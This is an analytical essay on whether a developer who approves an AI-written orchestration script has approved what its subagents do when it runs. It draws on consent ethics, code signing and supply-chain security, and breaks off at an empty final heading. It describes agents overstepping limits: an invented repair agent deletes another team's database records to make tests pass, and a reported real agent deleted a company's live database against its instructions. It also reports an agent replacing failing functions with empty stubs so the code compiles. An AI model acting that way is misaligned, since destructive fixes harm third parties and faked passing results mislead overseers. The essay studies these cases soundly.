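# Whether human review of agent-written code counts as approval of what the code does when it runs

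## A script that starts agents, and the person asked to approve it

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software at a person's request. Some now also write programs that start more AI agents, dozens or hundreds at a time, and the tools that run these programs often ask a person for permission first. The person looks at the program, or at a summary of it, and says yes. It is not obvious how much of the program's behavior that approval covers. The program may do things that nobody had in mind when the person said yes, and whether anyone approved those things then matters to colleagues and perhaps to courts.

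### Source, run and effect

A program starts out as text, called source code or source, written in a language strict enough for a computer to follow. A run is one instance of a computer carrying out that text, and the same source can run any number of times. Source does nothing until it runs, just as a recipe changes nothing in a kitchen until someone cooks from it.

Runtime behaviour is everything a program does in a particular run, including what it causes other systems to do. An effect is one change in the world that a run causes, such as a deleted file, a sent message or an altered database.

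Software teams have long used code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change to the code before the team accepts and runs it. Approval here means a person's decision, based on what they had in front of them, that something may go ahead.

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, where typed commands can do anything from listing files to erasing a disk. It chooses each step based on what it has seen so far. Its prompt is the text that tells it what to do, usually a few sentences of English. A subagent is an agent started by a program or another agent. An orchestration script is a program that mainly starts agents, gives them prompts and combines their results. The prompts are written in the script, so they are part of its source.

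### How a dynamic workflow works

Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a feature called dynamic workflows, in which it writes orchestration scripts. Anthropic released the feature as a research preview in the last week of May 2026, according to its release notes, *Week 22 · May 25–29, 2026* (2026), and has since made it generally available. In *Dynamic Workflow*, Teknium describes a version for the agent tool Hermes and says it is modeled on Claude Code's feature.

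The user describes a task in ordinary words. Claude, the language model inside Claude Code, writes a JavaScript file, and separate software runs it in the background. Most of what the file can do is standard JavaScript, but a few special functions make it an orchestration script. Anthropic's user guide to the feature, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, explains these functions. The function `agent()` starts one subagent with a given prompt, `pipeline()` starts one for each item in a list, and `parallel()` runs several agent tasks at once and waits for all of them to finish.

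The script itself cannot open a file or run a command. Subagents do all the reading, editing and command-line work, and the script only controls when they start and how their answers are used. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that each subagent works in its own context window, with its own instructions and a record of what it has read and done, separate from the user's conversation with Claude. So the script determines which requests are sent and in what order, but the subagents decide how to fulfill them.

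Without a workflow, Claude decides turn by turn what to do next. In Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026), Thariq Shihipar and Sid Bidasaria, engineers who work on Claude Code, give reasons for moving the plan into a script. On a long job, a single model tends to stop early and declare the work done, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. A loop in a script would continue through the remaining items. A single model also favours its own findings when it has to check them, and it gradually loses details of the original request, including instructions about what not to do.

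By default, a workflow can have up to 16 agents working at once, and no run can start more than 1,000 in total. The user cannot give a script new input while it is running. The run pauses by itself only when an agent needs permission for an action or the user's account reaches its usage limit. Anthropic advises people who want to sign off between stages to run each stage as a separate workflow. A user can watch the agents work and stop them at any time, but Claude Code prompts anyone about the plan as a whole only at launch.

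### Who sees the launch prompt

At that point, the command-line version shows the user a list of the planned phases (a phase is a group of agents under a title). The user can start the run, cancel it, or read the raw script before deciding. If the workflow comes with the tool or a plug-in, or was saved earlier, the user can also start it and choose not to be asked again in the same project. Claude Code does not offer that option for a script Claude has just written. The desktop app instead shows a card with the workflow's name, the list of phases and a caution about cost. A person can therefore approve the script based on a few titles, without reading it.

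Often no person sees the launch prompt. Whether someone does depends on the permission mode, the setting that controls which actions Claude Code may take without asking.

| Permission mode | What the mode does | When a person sees the launch prompt |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Manual | Claude Code asks before most edits, commands and network connections | Every run, unless the user has chosen to skip the question for that workflow |
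| Accept edits | File edits in the project folder go ahead without a question | Same as manual |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions in the user's place | First launch only, and never while the ultracode setting is on |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything goes ahead without a question or a check | Never |
| Non-interactive use (`claude -p`, Agent SDK) | A command or another program drives Claude Code | Never |

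When the ultracode setting (third row) is on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task without waiting for the user to ask.

The row for auto mode matters most in practice. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code since version 2.1.283 of Claude Code. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, recommends it for workflows. In auto mode, Claude Code saves the user's first yes in their settings as standing consent and starts later workflows without a launch prompt, even when they are quite different scripts for quite different tasks. Someone who keeps the default may see only one launch prompt.

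If nobody saw the script, it is hard to claim that anybody approved that particular script, let alone what it did. The question is more difficult when a user read the script carefully and said yes.

### One script, two runs

The following example is invented, though the task is close to one that Anthropic suggested to users when it released the feature. A team has a program that requests data over the network with a command called `fetch()`. The team has since written a replacement, `HttpClient`, and wants every old call changed. A developer asks Claude Code for a workflow, and Claude writes this:

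```javascript
export const meta = { name: 'migrate-fetch', description: 'Move fetch() calls to HttpClient' }
const runTests = 'Run the test suite. Reply PASS, or list the failing tests.'

const list = await agent('List the files in src/ that call fetch(), one per line.')
await pipeline(list.split('\n'), file =>
  agent(`In ${file}, replace every fetch() call with HttpClient.`))

let result = await agent(runTests)
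while (result !== 'PASS') {
  await agent(`Find out why these tests fail and fix the cause: ${result}`)
  result = await agent(runTests)
}
```

A reader who has never programmed can follow most of the script because the quoted parts are in English. The first line gives the workflow a name and a description. The second stores a prompt that the script uses more than once. Then one agent lists the files that contain the old call, and the script splits the answer into separate file names. For each name, the script starts another agent to rewrite the calls in that file, with the name in place of `${file}`.

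The last five lines are the repair loop. One agent runs the test suite, a collection of small checks that the program still works, and reports the result. While the report is anything other than PASS, the script starts a repair agent, gives it the list of failures and has the tests run again. Shihipar and Bidasaria call this pattern "loop until done" and recommend it for jobs where the amount of work isn't known beforehand.

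Suppose that the developer is in manual mode. She opens the raw script, reads all of it and selects yes.

In run A, the first agent finds forty files and forty agents rewrite them. Two tests fail. A repair agent finds that `HttpClient` requires a web address in a slightly different form and corrects the two affected files, and the tests pass. Every change is in the team's own project files.

In run B, the script is identical. Forty agents again rewrite forty files, but this time the failing test reads customer records from a database that the team shares with two other teams. The repair agent finds that some records have no country code and decides that they are causing the failure. A configuration file in the project contains the database password, and the permission rules happen to allow database commands, so the agent deletes every record without a country code. The tests pass, the loop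 ends and the workflow finishes normally. The next morning, another team discovers that some of its data is gone.

The repair agent in run B followed its prompt, which was to find out why the tests failed and fix the cause. In its own judgment, it had done so.

Run B is plausible. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using about 50 dynamic workflows over 11 days to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.) Two minutes into the run to translate all 1,448 files, agents that shared a folder began running commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved work. Sumner had Claude edit the workflow to forbid those commands. Later, he wanted the code to compile, meaning that the computer could turn it into a runnable program without errors, and Claude responded by replacing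 the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which do compile. These mishaps were milder than run B because they stayed within the project and Sumner was watching closely enough to catch them.

A case from April 2026 was much worse, although it involved only one coding agent and no orchestration script. The agent, Cursor running on a Claude model, was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, it found a mismatch in login credentials and chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live customer database and its backups. It had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. The company's founder said in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*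 that the deletion took a single call to the cloud provider. Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from him. But the repair agent in run B does the same thing when it finds a mismatch and deletes what does not match.

### The argument that she approved run B

Did the developer approve run B? She never saw the command that deleted the records and would have refused it if asked. But she read the whole script, including the line about fixing the cause, and let it run. There is a short, four-premise argument that this counts as approval.

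1. *Identity.* The script that the developer approved is the script that ran. This is plausible because Claude Code saves the script of every run as a file, which she can open afterwards and compare with what she read.

2. *Comprehension.* The developer understood the script, in the sense that she knew whatever its text settles about what it will do. This is plausible because the script has ten lines, much of it is plain English, and she is a programmer who read it to the end.

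3. *Determination.* The text of the script settles the effects of running it. This is plausible because computers follow their instructions, and Claude Code even stops workflow scripts from reading the clock or drawing random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same requests to its agents.

4. *Transfer.* Someone who approves a thing also approves the effects that she understands it to have. This is plausible because a landlord who agrees to the removal of a wall, knowing that the ceiling will come down with it, cannot say afterwards that he agreed only to the wall.

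*Conclusion.* The developer approved the effects of run B, including the deletion of the records.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the text settles the effects, and she knew whatever the text settles, then she knew the effects. If the script that ran was also the one she approved, her approval extends to those effects. Anyone who thinks she did not approve run B has to reject at least one of the four premises.

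## What approving something covers

The transfer premise, that approving a thing means approving its understood effects, seems the safest of the four premises. It seems right in the case of the landlord's wall and ceiling.

The premise holds for effects that follow whatever anyone decides next, such as the ceiling falling with the wall, but it can fail for effects that depend on someone else's choice. Suppose a woman lends her brother her car, knowing that he will speed because he always does, and asks him not to. He speeds. She approved the loan and understood that it would lead to speeding, yet hardly anyone would say that she approved the speeding, because her brother chose to do it. The repair in run B seems closer to the speeding than to the ceiling's fall, because the script left the repair agent to choose it.

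### Approval and its neighbors

Approving something is different from predicting or endorsing it. The developer may predict that some tests will fail once forty files have changed, whether or not she lets the run start. She may also let a clumsy script run because rewriting it isn't worth an afternoon, or refuse to run one she admires just before a weekend.

Tolerating something means not stopping it when one could. Claude Code lets a user stop a workflow at any time, but O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, warns against the kind of inference that would treat the user's silence during the run as continued consent. If silence counts as consent, people consent to everything they do not actively protest against, although they may have failed to notice or understand what was going on. A developer who is at lunch while an agent deletes records has not even tolerated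 the deletion, since she doesn't know about it.

Accepting a risk comes closest to approval. A patient who agrees to an operation with a one-in-a-hundred chance of nerve damage accepts that risk, and if the damage occurs despite careful surgery, she cannot say that the surgeon wronged her. But she accepted only the risk of careful surgery, so her consent does not excuse a surgeon who was drunk. The developer likewise accepts some risk of bad edits when she starts forty agents, but it would take a further argument to show that she approved a deletion in a shared database.

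Approval is a kind of permission, so the philosophy of consent is relevant to it. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill treat consent as a waiver. People have standing obligations to one another, such as not to cut each other, and a patient who consents to surgery waives that obligation for a particular operation. *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), a review of the book, points out that on this view open-heart surgery calls for a different standard of consent than checking a pulse, because the patient waives different things. The developer's approval similarly waives, for one run, the ordinary expectation that nobody rewrites her project without asking.

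However, the developer can only waive what others owe to her. Two other teams also relied on the records in run B, and she could not give up their claims. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open problems, raises the same problem about bystanders, since an agent's actions can affect people who never dealt with it and it is unclear whose consent should govern those effects. Even if the developer had fully approved the deletion, the other teams would still have had a complaint, partly against her.

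### One act under two descriptions

Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. It doesn't follow that he wanted to marry his mother, because he didn't know who she was. Wanting, believing and hoping are attitudes toward something under a particular description, and they may not hold under another true description of the same thing. Philosophers call this referential opacity.

O'Neill argues in *Some limits of informed consent* that consent is also opaque. People consent to a proposition that describes an action. They do not necessarily consent to what it entails if they do not see the entailment, or to what the action causes if they do not know the causal link, even when that link is common knowledge. O'Neill's example is Alder Hey, a Liverpool hospital where doctors had taken organs from children who had died. Some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue and objected that they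 had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill writes that the parents were right "as a point of logic", even though organs are made of tissue.

The deletion in run B can also be described both as an attempt to repair a failing test and as the destruction of customer data that three teams used. The script that the developer approved contained instructions to repair failing tests but nothing about customer data.

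Opacity does not refute the transfer premise, because that premise covers only effects that the approver understands, and O'Neill's argument in this paper is about people who don't know something. A parent who signed knowing that the hospital meant to take organs would have had much less to object to. In the 2001 paper, O'Neill goes further and suggests that a patient may not regard even the likely consequences of an operation as something she consented to. That seems too strong if she knew about them. A man who agrees to an appendectomy knowing that it leaves a scar cannot later complain that he didn't permit the scar. Opacity does defeat a looser inference that people make after an accident, which is that anyone who approved the script also approved whatever the script caused.

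To deal with opacity, O'Neill would give people a limited amount of accurate information, easy ways to get more, and the chance to withdraw their consent. She rejects longer approval forms that spell out every consequence. Any description can always be more detailed, so perfectly specific consent is impossible, and a long list of propositions overwhelms the reader.

Claude Code's launch prompt in the command line comes fairly close to this, with its short list of phases and the raw script behind it. But it would not have helped in run B. The developer asked for more and read everything there was, but no agent had yet chosen to delete anything. By the time she could have stopped the run, the records were gone. O'Neill concedes that some consent cannot be undone. For example, a surgeon cannot put back an appendix. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes a further problem with using several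 agents, which is that one may carry on after the user withdraws consent partway through.

### What she meant and what she showed

If opacity were applied strictly, very little would count as approved. The developer approved a prompt that tells agents to replace every `fetch()` call in a list of files. She never saw the forty rewrites, and the script does not describe them individually, but nobody doubts that she approved them. An account of approval has to explain how a general approval covers particular things.

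In *The Scope of Consent*, Dougherty (2021) asks what determines the scope of someone's consent, meaning the range of actions they permit by consenting. Woodard's review of the book gives the example of a woman who tells a friend he can stay at her summer home while she is away. Can he bring his partner or his dog?

On one view, what a homeowner's consent covers depends on what she intends to permit. Consent matters because it gives people control over what others may do to them, and choosing whether to consent is worth little if they can't also choose what they consent to. A stricter view also requires her to communicate her intention, so her friend's dog may come only if she means to allow it and the friend understands that she does. Dougherty rejects both views and gives more weight to the public meaning of what she says. On this account, if she says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing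 a golden retriever, and the dog is a Labrador, she has still permitted the Labrador, even if she privately wanted no Labradors in the house. Alexander, Hurd and Westen disagree with Dougherty in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, arguing that consent is an attitude and can change what others may do even if no one communicates it.

Dougherty holds that evidence fixes the scope of consent. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) quotes his principle, which has three conditions. First, the person has given consent and has not withdrawn it. Second, the reliable evidence available to the other party sufficiently supports the interpretation that she intends her consent to apply to the action. Third, the evidence the other party would have after making the inquiries he ought to make supports the same interpretation. How much support is enough depends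 partly on what would happen if he got it wrong.

This view handles both awkward examples. "Your dog" covers the Labrador because any sensible listener would take it that way. "Tissue" does not cover a child's heart if the parents reasonably took the word to mean small samples and the doctors could have found that out by asking.

The principle has a strange consequence, which Ichikawa illustrates with a patient who agrees to a biopsy in faltering English. Before the doctor checks, there is too little evidence, so the biopsy falls outside the patient's consent. Once the doctor learns more about how the patient speaks, the biopsy falls within it, although the patient has done nothing in between. Ichikawa would rather say that the patient either consented or didn't, and that the doctor has a separate duty to make sure. Woodard worries that people who disagree about what someone consented to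 will also disagree about which evidence counts, so the principle may settle few real disputes.

The choice between these theories matters little for run B. The developer did not intend to permit the deletion of shared records, and she communicated no such permission. The evidence is also against her having permitted it. The workflow's description was about moving network calls, the script contained no mention of a database, the deletion was hard to reverse, and asking her would have taken a few minutes.

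The prompt told the agent to fix the cause, and the permission rules allowed its database command. Both facts count toward approval. But a rule that allows database commands only determines what the agent can do, and is not a request to delete records. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems keep the two separate. Its participants cared whether the system allowed an action, whether the action matched what they had wanted, and whether they could undo it.

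### Three rules

Disputes about approval after an accident tend to rely on one of three rules for how far it reaches.

Under the *causal rule*, a person who approves something approves everything it causes. Applying the rule takes only records of the approval and of what happened, so nobody has to work out what anyone was thinking. The rule also stops reviewers from disowning whatever they failed to notice. If they could disown it, careless reviewers would have the best defense, and colleagues could place little trust in any reviewer's approval.

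Under the *foresight rule*, approval covers the effects that the approver could reasonably have foreseen. This is close to how people ordinarily talk. If the landlord says he never realized the wall held up the ceiling, and a beam rested on it in plain view, his tenants will tell him he should have known. The rule excuses him only for effects that any careful person would have missed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a similar rule in medicine, the reasonable person standard, which requires doctors to disclose whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant.

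Under the *description rule*, approval covers only what fits the description the person approved. This respects her decision, because applying her approval to anything else would misreport what she judged could go ahead. The description has to be public, or she could narrow her approval afterwards by reporting what she had privately had in mind. Dougherty's appeal to evidence provides a public way to read the description.

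Four cases show how the rules differ. In the first three, the developer's script contains an extra instruction, which has to be a prompt because a workflow script cannot delete anything itself.

*The skipped command.* The last line of the script is a plain-English instruction for an agent to delete the folder `backups/`, and the developer scrolls past it. The deletion is approved under all three rules, because she caused it by saying yes, would have foreseen it if she had read the line, and let the text containing it run. People who sign a page unread generally mean to permit what it says, so a defender of the intention theory would have trouble objecting that she never meant to permit the deletion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers regard consent as valid when someone had a fair opportunity to understand and did not take it.

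So approval can cover more than the approver understood. The developer's approval covered the deletion, even though she didn't know about it, because it was plainly there to read. Under the description rule, her approval would not have covered the deletion if she had seen only a card with phase titles and none of them mentioned backups.

In the disguised command case, whoever wrote the script has stored the same instruction as scrambled characters under the name `testConfig`, and the script unscrambles it just before handing it to an agent. She approved this deletion under the causal rule. She did not approve it under the foresight rule, unless the scrambled text should have made a careful reader suspicious. She also did not approve it under the description rule, because the text in front of her misdescribed the action, and O'Neill holds that consent to a misdescription does not make the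 action legitimate.

Ordinary judgment supports the foresight rule less clearly than its defenders might expect. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) concludes from a series of studies that most laypeople regard consent as compatible with fraud, which contradicts the prevailing theories. On that view, a reviewer who was tricked into approving code still approved it. But people do not treat all lies alike. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) examines one proposed explanation, that lies about the core of an act seem to defeat consent while lies about its incidental features do not. Hiding a deletion in a job about network calls could count as either kind of lie.

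Suppose a reviewer approves a prompt for an agent to delete `build/${version}`, where `${version}` is the name of an outdated version of the program. The prompt works for months, until one day the name is blank. The prompt then reads "delete `build/`", and the agent deletes the folder that holds every version. Under the causal rule, the reviewer approved this deletion. Under the foresight rule, the answer depends on whose foresight matters, since experienced programmers know about blank values and newcomers often don't. Under the description rule, a sensible reader would take her approval as permission to delete one old version, though a very literal reader could say she approved deleting the whole folder, because the text determines what happens when the name is blank.

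In Run B, under the causal rule, the developer approved the deletion, another team's lost sale the next morning because a customer's record was missing, and whatever followed from that. Under the description rule, she did not approve the deletion, for the same reasons it fell outside the scope of her consent.

The foresight rule gives no clear answer for run B. She could probably have foreseen that an agent might do something destructive while repairing a test, especially after the PocketOS deletion had been in the news, but she could not have foreseen that it would delete every customer record without a country code. Both descriptions fit the same event, so foresight is opaque in the same way as consent, in that it depends on how the event is described. The rule cannot be applied until someone picks a description. If they pick a broad one, every well-publicized disaster makes the next one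 easier to foresee, so users who read about disasters would count as approving more and more of them.

| Case | Causal rule | Foresight rule | Description rule |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Skipped command | Approved | Approved | Approved, if the script itself was in front of her |
| Disguised command | Approved | Not approved, unless the disguise looked suspicious | Not approved |
| Unusual input | Approved | Depends on whose foresight counts | Not approved, on a sensible reading |
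| Run B | Approved | Depends on how broadly one describes the effect | Not approved |

The causal rule gives the same answer in every row, so it cannot distinguish a developer who ignored a plain instruction from one who fell for a trick. Most people who ask whether a developer approved something want to know which of these happened. The best argument for the rule, that approvers shouldn't be able to disown results, is about who is accountable for those results. People can be accountable for things they never approved, as dog owners are for bites.

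The foresight rule also has trouble with the case of the speeding brother, whose sister foresaw what he would do but did not approve it. The description rule handles these cases best, if we read the description as a sensible person would. Its weakness is that whoever writes the description has a lot of influence over what the approval covers.

### "Do whatever it takes"

If the prompt in the repair loop had been "Do whatever it takes to get the tests to pass," the description, read literally, would cover deleting the records, because that was one way to make the tests pass. The description rule would then give the same answer as the causal rule.

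People do not normally take phrases like "whatever it takes" literally. Someone who tells a moving company to do whatever it takes to get a piano into her apartment has probably agreed to let them take a door off its hinges, and perhaps a window out of its frame, but she has not agreed to let them saw the legs off the piano. Nor can she give them permission to knock down the neighbor's fence, because it is not hers. "Whatever it takes" gives the movers more room than "carry it up the stairs" would, but they still have to interpret it in light of what she obviously wants.

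According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving a doctor carte blanche, but more readily accept arrangements that the patient can reverse, as when she asks the doctor to spare her the details until she says otherwise. The standing consent in Claude Code's auto mode is similar. A user who understands the setting and can change it has validly agreed not to be asked before each launch. But it is hard to see how that agreement could also be a judgment about scripts that Claude had not yet written.

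Medical researchers face this problem when they store blood or data for studies that nobody has designed yet. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* distinguishes blanket consent, which allows any future use, from broad consent, which leaves the aims of future studies open but sets limits. For example, broad consent might exclude commercial use, require an ethics committee to review each study, or let donors withdraw.

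Some people think even this is impossible. In *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples*, which reports interviews in Ghana and Kenya, one interviewee asked how anyone could consent to something they don't know. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* partly answers this by arguing that most uses of stored samples are innocuous, and that researchers can anticipate the ones that upset people, such as work on human cloning, and let donors opt out of them.

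In its strongest form, the interviewee's objection would rule out too much. Nobody who takes a psychedelic drug in therapy for the first time knows what it will be like, but some philosophers think a person can validly consent to the experience as long as she realizes how little she understands about it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* explains how this is possible by requiring her to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. To meet the last requirement, she and the other party must share an understanding of how the boundaries between them will change, but she does not need to predict everything that will happen within the new boundaries.

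A developer can therefore approve work that she knows she cannot foresee. If she tells a group of agents that they may change anything in the folder `src/` to get the tests to pass, she approves every edit they make there for that purpose, even ones that would astonish her, because she knows what she has opened up to them. But if she says "whatever it takes" without realizing that the agents can reach a shared database from the computer they are on, she is mistaken about what she has opened up to them. In run B, the database password was in a configuration file that the script didn't refer to.

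## Whether the code that runs is the code that was approved

The identity premise holds in run B because Claude Code ran the same ten lines the developer read, and she can check this against the saved copy. In other cases, the code can change between approval and execution. A colleague may edit a saved workflow, a build system may turn clean source into a tampered program, or a tool may fetch whatever version now has the approved name. The premise then holds only if something ties the approval to one particular text.

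A saved copy helps only if someone compares it with the approved text, and most people would do that only after something had gone wrong. A cryptographic hash lets a computer make the comparison before every run.

### Hashes and signatures

A computer stores a script as a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. A hash function turns a sequence of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same bytes always give the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

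A tool could use a hash to tie an approval to the exact script the developer saw. It hashes the script it shows her and, if she approves, stores the hash with her answer. Just before the run, it hashes the file it is about to execute. If the two hashes differ, it refuses to start or asks her again.

Some different scripts must have the same hash, because there are more possible scripts than hashes. But finding such a pair by trying one script after another would take about 2^128 attempts, or about 10^19 years at a trillion attempts per second.

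A hash on its own doesn't show who approved the file, but a digital signature does. The signer has a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Her software hashes the file and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can hash the file and use the public key to check the signature. The check fails if even one byte of the file has changed or if the signature was made with a different key.

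A public key is only a number, so a certificate connects it to a name. According to Microsoft's *about_Signing*, a help page for the scripting language PowerShell, a public certification authority verifies the signer's identity for a fee and then issues the certificate.

A valid signature shows that someone with the named party's key signed this file, and that nobody has changed the file since. It does not show that the code is safe or that anyone read it. Microsoft tells people to examine every command before they sign a script, but the signing software cannot check whether they did. The sample signing script on the same Microsoft page takes a file name, finds a certificate and signs the file without displaying it.

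Even the evidence of who signed is reliable only to the extent that the key is protected. Microsoft warns that malicious programs may be able to sign scripts on a user's behalf if her key and certificate are on her computer, and recommends a setting that protects the key. A coding agent with access to her command line might also be able to sign scripts on her behalf.

### What Windows and macOS check

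PowerShell's execution policy determines which scripts it will run on Windows. Under AllSigned, every script needs a signature from a publisher the user trusts, even if she wrote the script herself. Under RemoteSigned, only scripts from the internet need one. Restricted blocks all scripts, Unrestricted allows unsigned scripts but warns about those from outside the local network, and Bypass runs everything without a warning.

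PowerShell's AllSigned policy ties permission to a script's exact text, because any edit breaks the signature. But when a script comes from an unfamiliar publisher, PowerShell offers the user an "Always run" option. If she chooses it, PowerShell stops prompting her about that publisher, so her approval also covers scripts the publisher has not yet written. Microsoft also notes that a signed script can still be malicious.

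PowerShell's RemoteSigned policy does even less to control coding agents. A script that an agent writes on the developer's computer counts as local, so it needs no signature. PowerShell recognizes downloaded scripts by a mark that browsers add, but some other ways of downloading don't add it, so those scripts can also run unsigned.

Microsoft's help page says that PowerShell's execution policy "isn't a security system that restricts user actions", since users can type a blocked script's contents at the command line instead. In 2008, Microsoft compared the policies to seatbelts, which people should wear but can always take off. *Review Windows PowerShell and AppLocker*, a Microsoft training page, says that a policy can only check whether a script was downloaded and whether it has a signature.

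Companies that want a real barrier can use App Control for Business, which lets administrators decide which programs may run on their Windows computers. Microsoft classes App Control as a security feature that qualifies for security fixes, and the execution policy as an extra layer of defense that does not. According to Microsoft's *How App Control works with PowerShell*, PowerShell either blocks a script that the App Control policy does not approve or runs it with restrictions.

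An administrator can identify an approved program in several ways, which differ in what happens when the program changes. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* describes them under the product's earlier name.

| Rule based on | What it allows | After an update |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Hash | One exact file | The new version does not run until an administrator adds its hash |
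| File name | Files with a given original name | The new version usually runs, since updates rarely change the name |
| File path | Whatever is at a given location | The new version runs if it is in the same place |
| Publisher | Anything that a given company signs | The new version runs |

Microsoft gives the example of an administrator who uses publisher rules for commercial software and a hash rule for an unsigned program that her company wrote. The commercial programs can update without her involvement, so she is trusting the vendors to keep releasing acceptable software. Whenever the in-house program changes, she has to update the policy, which gives her a chance to review the change.

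Apple uses a different system, called notarization, for Mac apps that developers distribute outside its App Store. An automated service scans each app a developer submits for malware and signing problems, usually in less than an hour. If it finds none, it issues a ticket that the developer attaches to the app. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks apps when they launch, looks for the ticket. Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* says that notarization is not App Review, the process for apps in the store.

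A notarization ticket records that a scan found nothing wrong with an app, but Apple can override it. According to Apple's *Notarization*, if the app later turns out to be malicious, Apple issues a revocation ticket that refers to the app's hash. Gatekeeper then blocks the app, even though its bytes have not changed and the original ticket is still attached. So a matching hash shows that this is the app Apple cleared, but not that Apple would still clear it.

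### When the source is clean and the program is not

Reviewers usually read source code, while users often run a program that other software has built from it. A signature on the finished program protects it against later tampering, but a program altered before signing still gets a valid signature.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described the extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into a form that a computer can run. Thompson showed that a tampered compiler could add hidden behavior to the programs it translates, including new versions of itself. Reading the source would not reveal this behavior, because it would appear in neither the programs' source nor the compiler's.

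In the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in December 2020, intruders got into the system that built Orion, the company's network management software, and made it add their code to the product. Someone reading the company's own source would not have found that code. SolarWinds signed and released the updates as usual, so the signatures were valid, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them.

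In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. The backdoor depended on a piece of code that was in the packaged release files but not in the project's public source repository. The attacker was the maintainer who prepared the release, and had spent more than two years earning the project's trust. A signature would not have helped, because the attacker was entitled to sign the release.

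One defense is to make builds reproducible, so that anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets a program with the same hash. Independent builders can then compare hashes, which would expose a compromised build server but not a tampered compiler that they all use.

The developer's workflow has no such build step, because Claude Code executes the same JavaScript it showed her. But her script runs on Claude Code and sends its prompts to a model, and she didn't approve the contents of either. Thompson's point applies to both. If Anthropic updated either one, the hash of her script would stay the same.

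### Who reviewed which version

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, 2025) is a framework for protecting software on its way from author to user. Its build track covers the step from source code to finished program and requires provenance, a record of what the program was built from and how. Version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a track for the source code.

The source track has four levels, each building on the one before. Level 1 requires a version control system, which stores every version of a project. Level 2 requires a lasting history and, as each version is created, a record of how it came about. At level 3 the system enforces the organization's own rules for changes, and at level 4 two trusted people must agree to every change in a protected part of the project.

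SLSA's *Source* requires the approval to apply to the final version of the code, so if the author changes anything during the review, someone has to review the change too. The approval also applies only to one context, such as a particular branch of a particular project, so copying fully reviewed code somewhere else normally requires a new review. The system must show reviewers clearly what will result if they accept the change.

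SLSA uses "trusted person" to mean a human. If a developer submits a script that Claude wrote, she can count as one of the two required people, and a colleague has to be the other. If the agent submits it under its own identity, two humans have to review it. An organization can exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, but only if no single person can influence the bot's identity or code. A coding agent that does whatever its user tells it to would have trouble meeting that condition.

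These rules provide good evidence of who agreed to which text and much less evidence of how carefully anyone read it. Under SLSA, reviews should cover at least the properties relevant to security, but a record of two approvals looks the same whether the reviewers spent an hour or ten seconds on the code.

### Approving a name

SLSA distinguishes a revision, a fixed snapshot of a project, from a named reference such as `main`, which people can move from one snapshot to another. Approving `main` covers the same code as approving the revision it currently refers to, but only until someone moves `main`.

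Claude Code's option to skip the launch prompt for a saved workflow is an approval of the second kind. So is the permission rule `Workflow(<name>)`, which does the same for unattended runs. Both identify the workflow by name.

Suppose the developer saves her script as `migrate-fetch` in the project folder, which she shares with her team, and chooses not to be asked again. A month later, a colleague changes the repair prompt from "fix the cause" to "do whatever it takes". The edit changes the script's hash but not its name. If her approval were tied to the hash, Claude Code would have to ask her about the new text.

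Anthropic explains that a user can edit a saved workflow and run it again under the same name by changing the file, reloading, and typing the command. Its guide does not mention a stored hash or a new launch prompt after an edit. It describes the choice made at the launch prompt as lasting "from now on", which suggests that the edited script would run without another prompt.

The name can also start to refer to a different file without anyone editing the old one. If a project workflow and a personal workflow have the same name, Claude Code runs the project's. If several folders within a large project contain workflows with the same name, it runs the one closest to the folder the user is working in. So a colleague could change what `/migrate-fetch` does on the developer's computer by adding a workflow with that name to the shared project.

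On the description rule, the developer's choice not to be asked again plausibly gives permission to run whatever the team keeps under that name for that purpose. People make a similar arrangement when they subscribe to a newspaper. But that approves the people who can edit the file. It doesn't support the identity premise, which requires that she approved this script.

Tying approval to a script's exact content also has drawbacks. If Claude Code asked again after every corrected typo, some users would soon say yes without looking, so their approvals would be recorded more precisely but involve less judgment. A script's hash also doesn't cover its input. A saved workflow can take a list of files or a configuration object when it starts, so the same approved script can act on a different folder each time.

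### Approving the exact effect

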